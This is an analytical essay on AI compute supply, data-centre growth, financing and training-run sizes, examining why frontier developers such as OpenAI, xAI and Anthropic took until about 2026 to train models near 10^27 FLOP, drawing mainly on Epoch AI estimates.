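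Those percentages are better evidence of a shortage in packaging than in memory. Epoch AI compared the packaging that chip designers used with what TSMC and others could have produced, so a figure above 90% means there was little spare capacity. For memory, it compared purchases with the size of the market in dollars, and AI companies could make up most of that market whether or not memory was scarce. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%, which is consistent with a shortage, but newer chips also carry more memory.

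Packaging capacity limited the total number of chips, but a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed only 290,000 H100s, under 2% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. The shortage did not make such a run impossible, though a shortage can make a company reluctant to commit so many chips to one model.

Money was even less of an obstacle for OpenAI. Its cloud compute bill for 2025 would exceed $15 billion, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. At Grok 4's price of 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a 10^27 FLOP run would cost $1 billion, about a fifteenth of that bill. Anthropic would have found it harder, because the run would have taken about a quarter of the $4.1 billion it reportedly spent on training that year.

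Some signs in early 2025 suggested that companies were not buying all the capacity they could. Lockwood linked the GPT-4.5 team's remarks about data to reports that Microsoft had paused some data-centre projects. The pauses are more likely to reflect decisions about particular sites than a capital limit, whether from a shortage of money or a loss of interest in expanding. Microsoft still planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised its capital spending plan to $85 billion.

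### How fast the largest site grew

Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or increased by a factor of 3.3 a year. It fitted a line to ten past records, several of which the same site set as it expanded. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and capacities to allow for errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

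Forecasters who relied on the older record of AI clusters would have expected slower building. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had grown 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. At that pace, the 100,000 H100-equivalents of September 2024 would have become about 500,000 by late May 2026, when the largest site had 760,000. This is reasonable evidence that construction went faster than the earlier trend. It is not conclusive, because 2.5 lies within the range of Epoch AI's error test and a data centre is not always a single cluster.

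The extra capacity came from both larger sites and better chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3 times a year. Dividing one rate by the other gives the growth in computing capacity per watt:

3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year

Growth by a factor of 3.3 a year is slower than the factor of 4 to 5 that the trend lines assumed for training compute. But companies could also train for longer. Epoch AI found in 2024 that training runs had been getting about 20% longer each year, and 3.3 × 1.2 is 4.0. If companies had kept lengthening their runs and had used the largest site to train a single model each time, construction would have supported growth at the lower end of the forecast range. Between GPT-4 and Astra, the record grew by a factor of 2.6 to 3.6 a year.

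### Money and power in 2026

By 2026 the largest companies were spending at a rate few early forecasts had assumed. Their capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to a February headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* reports that five of them planned to spend $660 billion to $690 billion that year, and that all the large cloud companies said supply rather than demand was holding them back. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found that even close to $700 billion would not buy enough computing power to meet demand, partly because some of the money goes to leases and power contracts for later years.

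Executives have a reason to blame supply, since the alternative is telling investors that customers want less. But Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from separate estimates of use and capacity. Its *AI scaling* found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them.

The AI companies were also spending far more. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's spending on compute grew fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 23 times its total for 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had committed about $50 billion for the year, roughly three times its 2025 bill. Revenue helped pay for this. The two companies' combined annualised revenue reached $105 billion in August, 50 times its level at the start of 2024.

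Anthropic's expansion is a direct test of whether money was the limit. If it had been, lenders would have refused to fund the expansion, but they did not. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion of annualised revenue, the company announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google's TPUs, which are AI chips comparable to Nvidia's, and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Much of this financing was arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

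The lenders wanted protection in case Anthropic stopped paying, and Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, backed $30 billion of the chip debt. The larger part of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. Investors asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't back, which is also last in line for repayment. Anthropic could therefore borrow a few billion dollars on its own credit at a higher interest rate, but needed its suppliers' help to borrow the rest. One successful deal at a fast-growing company is limited evidence about what a weaker company could borrow, or what Anthropic could have borrowed in 2023.

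Lenders in this arrangement release their funds in about 16 stages as the TPUs arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Paying in stages is a normal precaution and does not mean that the equipment is late. Still, the money was in place more than a year before much of the hardware, so the limit here is closer to construction than to capital.

Power is likely to be the slowest part to expand. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Epoch AI (2025) found this possible even at gigawatt scale. But in 2024 Epoch AI allowed three to five years for a company to arrange a large new supply of electricity. It described chip packaging and memory as the current limits and expected power to become the tightest limit by 2030. The evidence from 2023 to 2025 fits its description of the early limits, and the later scarcity of sites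 with power fits its forecast.

Expectations for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin suggest that some construction has slipped. In December 2025, Lee expected that the site could handle over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, nearly ten times what Fairwater Atlanta could do then. That corresponds to about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's June 2026 data give the Wisconsin site 890,000 in February 2027 and show no increase after that through April 2028. Microsoft may have delayed the site or scaled it back, or Epoch AI may have obtained better information.

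Growth in the size of the largest site is also due to stall. Epoch AI expects the next record after Colossus 2 to be set by a Google site called Goodnight, with 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027. That is about half of what the seven-month doubling would give. Even the fastest large sites take well over a year to build, so an unknown competitor that could open in mid-2027 would probably already be visible from satellites. Epoch AI also thinks future sites are more likely to open late than early.

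None of this prevented a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026, because several existing sites were large enough. It matters more for forecasts of larger runs in 2027 and 2028. Money could also limit those runs, since a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion upfront. Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep spending at that pace.

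### Paying for a place in the queue

For a single company, the limits set by construction and by money are often impossible to separate. When chips are scarce, the buyers who pay most or order earliest get them, and the others face what looks like a construction delay. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so any company that grows faster is taking a larger share. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

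The same applies to power and buildings. Anthropic and its data-centre partner Fluidstack worked with several developers who already had land, permits and grid connections. A company with less money would have had to apply for its own connection and wait. xAI's generators similarly shortened its wait in Memphis. In both cases, a forecast based only on construction times would have overestimated the delay that a rich buyer faced.

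A company that spends cautiously can run short of hardware later. Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025. In December Amodei accused some competitors of "YOLO-ing", or spending recklessly, and in February he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of them. Kim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic had underestimated demand and would probably be worse off for it. If so, Anthropic's computing power was limited in 2025 by how much the company was willing to commit, and then in 2026 by how quickly suppliers could make up the difference.

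Anthropic also began using xAI's data centers, which was a faster way to catch up than building its own. By June 2026, Epoch AI's data listed Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which xAI had built for Grok, and as one of the users of Colossus 2. This gave Anthropic access to hundreds of thousands of working chips but didn't add to the world's total.

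## The choice to use computing power for something other than one large run

In the spring of 2026, with Grok 5 already months late, xAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The site could have trained a model past 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the site at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^27 FLOP in 96 days at 40% utilisation. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of Colossus 2. Over 96 days that is up to $3.9 billion, about eight times what Grok 4 cost to train.

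Decisions to use computing power for something other than one large run probably account for most of the 16 months between the first site large enough for a 10^27 FLOP run and the first model that may have used that much. xAI could spare the chips for such a run, but at the start of 2025 OpenAI would have had to give up most of its research computing.

### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5

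Epoch AI explains that developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until about September 2024, when new techniques for training models to reason made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Tripling post-training took very little extra compute because post-training was so small.

Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, the cost of pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold figure is rough because Epoch AI had limited data and the saving varies across benchmarks.

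According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques that could make a smaller model better than GPT-4.5 to GPT-4.5 itself because doing so would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning requires a model to make many attempts, so every experiment is slower and more expensive with a larger model. The developer also needs time to design many good tasks and collect a lot of high-quality data.

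OpenAI was short of time because of its competitors. Anthropic's models had been better at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. By Epoch's account, OpenAI then took a smaller model, scaled up its post-training as far as time and data allowed, and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025.

A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to users. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it (trained a small model to imitate it). Brockman's later remarks suggest that it did matter. In Kantrowitz's spring 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that OpenAI had learned over the previous two years to balance a model's ability against the cost of running it, so "you don't necessarily go as big as you possibly could". He was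 speaking generally, so this is only indirect evidence about GPT-5.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, which covers experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure could be as high as $7 billion, depending on how OpenAI spread some of its costs over several years. If GPT-5's final run cost as much per operation as Grok 4's, it cost about $50 million, less than 1% of the 2025 total.

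This account is an outside reconstruction that OpenAI has not confirmed, but it fits a wider pattern. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, although the record had been growing fivefold a year. The models with the most training compute were often not the best. Forecasters who expected the next flagship model to set the next compute record were assuming something that had become less likely.

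### What a run of 10^27 operations would have displaced

Josh You estimated in Transformer that OpenAI had roughly 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible".

The figure of 200,000 is about right for 8-bit arithmetic, in which 184,000 H100s at 35% utilisation reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the same run needs about 320,000. OpenAI also had to answer users' questions, which takes 44% of its computing power according to an estimate cited by Transformer. That would leave 280,000 GPUs for all research, which is too few for the 16-bit run but enough for the 8-bit run, with 80,000 to 100,000 left for other research.

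In September 2026, Epoch AI published a lower estimate of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024: 386,000 H100-equivalents. The earlier estimate may have also counted older, slower GPUs. With 44% of the lower total serving users, 216,000 H100-equivalents remain, and a training run on 200,000 of them would have stopped nearly all other research.

Stopping other research would also have made the large run itself riskier. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a company needs experiments to confirm it has the right algorithms before it commits to a long run. Transformer offers Grok 4 as a possible example of what happens when a company skips those experiments. xAI used about ten times as much compute on Grok 4 as OpenAI did on GPT-5, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said xAI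 had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

You's analysis also covered a run of 2×10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the size of GPT-4's. OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100s for GPT-4, so the larger run would need 2.5 million A100s for three months. An H100 does the work of about three A100s, which reduces the number to roughly 800,000 H100s. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would halve that, to about as many chips as OpenAI had in total. So in early 2025 OpenAI could have chosen a run of 10^27 FLOP by greatly disrupting its other work, but it could not have done one of 2×10^27.

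### How much of a research budget goes to final runs

Even in a normal year, final training runs use a small part of a developer's research computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. Most of that $500 million was for GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale give a cost of about $390 million.

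One company in one year might have been unusual, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The researchers matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, since a developer pays for training before release. They converted each model's training compute into dollars:

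cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

They assumed 15 to 35% utilisation for pretraining and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values from those ranges.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
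| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the spending total still includes research on them. Denain and Wu also give utilisation in reinforcement learning as 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. Lower utilisation makes a final run more expensive and raises its share.

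The shares also measure money rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations. Even so, three companies of very different sizes spent most of their research computing budgets on something other than finished models.

A rough calculation applies OpenAI's 2024 share for final training runs, 9.6%, to later years. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's total computing power, averaged over each year. Epoch AI thinks research and serving users each took about half of the total in 2025. The 2026 row assumes the same split and another fourfold increase in the total, which outside forecasts of the company's power capacity suggest.

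| Year | Average H100-equivalents | Share for R&D | Left for final runs | FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 214,000 | 74% | 15,000 | 1.9×10^26 |
| 2025 | 900,000 | 50% | 43,000 | 5.5×10^26 |
| 2026 | 3.8 million | 50% | 181,000 | 2.3×10^27 |

The first row agrees with the size of GPT-4.5, but it was bound to come close because GPT-4.5's cost largely determined the 9.6%. The later rows are more useful. At its 2024 share, OpenAI would have had about half of 10^27 FLOP for all its final runs in 2025 combined. To pass 10^27 that year, it would have had to double the share and use all of it on one model. In 2026, the same run needs less than half of the computing power that the 2024 share would provide for final runs.

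Forecasters who started from the world's supply of chips also had to allow for its division among developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The second estimate depends on how long new chips take to install. Epoch AI's later figures for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world total if installation takes one quarter and 51% if it takes two.

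Multiplying these shares together gives OpenAI's final runs about half a percent of the world's working AI chips. Even a forecast of chip production as accurate as Dean's is therefore little help in predicting the size of the largest run without equally good estimates of the other shares, which can change in a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power about fourfold a year, while the world total has tripled each year. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies started with 20% of the total and these rates continued, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

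### The limit on how long a run can last

A company that won't commit more chips can try to reach the same total by training for longer, up to the practical limit of about nine months. Epoch AI's precise estimate is 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. A simple version of the reasoning gives the same figure. Suppose a model must be ready on a fixed date, training lasts L years, and the developer can't change the chips or the algorithms once it starts. If both together improve at a continuous rate g, then

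value of the run ∝ L × e^(−gL)

A longer training run performs more operations, but it has to start earlier, with worse technology. The value is highest when the run's length, L, equals 1/g, where g is the continuous annual rate at which technology improves. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much speed per dollar each year. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, so the best length is 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

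Finishing a 10^27 FLOP training run within the 8.6-month limit takes about 111,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Any forecast that put the crossing before a cluster of that size existed implied a run too long to be worthwhile. Colossus 1 passed that size between September 2024 and February 2025, so the limit on run length does not explain why nobody crossed 10^27 FLOP in 2025.

Companies also have a reason to stop a run well before the limit. By the same formula, a 100-day run gets 71% of the greatest possible value with 38% of the chip time, which frees the chips for other work. OpenAI may have done this with GPT-6 Astra. Training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year and would reach the limit in about May 2027. On that trend, a model released in September 2026 would have trained for about seven months, but the only published figure for Astra is 90 to 120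 days, from Infobae, which gives no source.

Seven months of training on Astra's chips, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, would have given 1.8×10^27 FLOP, about twice as much as the shorter run. At the growth rate in the trend forecasts, compute doubles every five or six months. If Infobae is right, the length of the run could explain a good part of the shortfall from those forecasts.

The limit on run length matters more for forecasts of when training runs will reach 10^28 FLOP. If total training compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year and run length 1.4-fold, compute growth drops to 3.2-fold a year once runs stop getting longer. The next tenfold increase would then take about 24 months instead of 18, unless developers add chips faster. Epoch AI's interval for when runs will stop getting longer is August 2025 to September 2029, which is too wide to adjust the forecasts precisely.

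### Whether larger pretraining had stopped paying

A rival explanation is that companies stopped making pretraining larger because it no longer improved their models much. Press reports in late 2024 claimed this, and GPT-4.5's disappointing reception seemed to confirm it. If this were the reason, developers would have stayed with smaller models, but if reasoning techniques had only temporarily offered larger gains for the same computing power, developers would return to larger runs once that advantage ended.

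In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that training compute would rise again, with GPT-6 probably using more than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. In the illustration above, post-training would grow from $2 million to $20 million in four months, matching pretraining, and to $200 million in eight. Epoch AI thought growth that fast could not last much more than a year, and that post-training would by then no longer be cheap. It also said that a shortage of good data or of reinforcement learning tasks might hold training back.

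The prediction was almost certainly right. OpenAI called Astra its largest run. At 40% utilisation, GPT-4.5's reported cluster and training duration imply between 1.2×10^26 and 5.7×10^26 FLOP, which is further evidence that GPT-4.5 passed 10^26. The bottom of Astra's likely range is slightly above the top of GPT-4.5's.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the increase went to pretraining. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Brockman told Kantrowitz in the spring that a model codenamed Spud was "a new base", with about two years of research behind it. It is not publicly known whether Astra was built on Spud. According to Artificial Analysis, which tests and compares models, OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size.

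Spud also makes it harder to date Astra's run. When Altman said on 12 March that OpenAI was training at Abilene, he could have meant Spud. Artificial Analysis lists April 2026 as the end of Astra's training data, so OpenAI was still adding data after he spoke. It could have added that data during one long run or during further training of an earlier base model. The idea that Anthropic used a larger pretraining run for Mythos is only an inference from the available hardware and the model's likely size.

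OpenAI's return to very large runs rules out the strongest version of the rival explanation, that more training compute had become useless. Its returns may still have weakened, since the runs had also become easier to afford. Brockman told Kantrowitz that pretraining is still worthwhile because the stages of training multiply one another's effects, and a model with better pretraining learns faster and makes fewer mistakes in the later stages. He has an interest in saying so, since OpenAI is spending heavily on the data centres that such runs need.

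### How far a shortage of chips caused the choice

Epoch AI's estimates show that this choice had become much easier by December 2025. A 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 290,000 H100-equivalents, which was 75% of OpenAI's total computing power in December 2024.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share needed for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
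| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 18% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 24% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 29% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 47% |

A company that started such a run on 1 January 2026 would have finished in April and, after three months of testing, released the model in about mid-July. Mythos 5 came out a little before that and Astra a little after. If either passed 10^27, its developer took on the larger run about as soon as it could without giving up most of its other work. The construction explanation therefore largely accounts for OpenAI's choice as well. There were enough chips for one run in early 2025, but not enough for that run, the experiments and the users together.

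The same argument doesn't work for xAI. It had 200,000 H100-equivalents at one site in February 2025 and far fewer users than OpenAI, yet Grok 4's training reached only about half of 10^27. The full run would have taken about five months, which was all the time between that date and Grok 4's release, so xAI would have had to release its next model months later. It chose the earlier release, and the following year it decided to rent computing power to Anthropic.

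Chips were still scarce when OpenAI made its largest run. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company didn't have enough computing power even for its two most important products, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, and Altman said in April, in remarks collected on the page *GPT 6*, that it had to "concentrate our compute" on the next generation of models. A shortage therefore did not by itself stop a company from training a very large model, but such a run now took a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power away from other work. Astra's 100,000 chips were equal to about 14% of the company's computing power at the end of 2025, and would have been 65% of it a year earlier.
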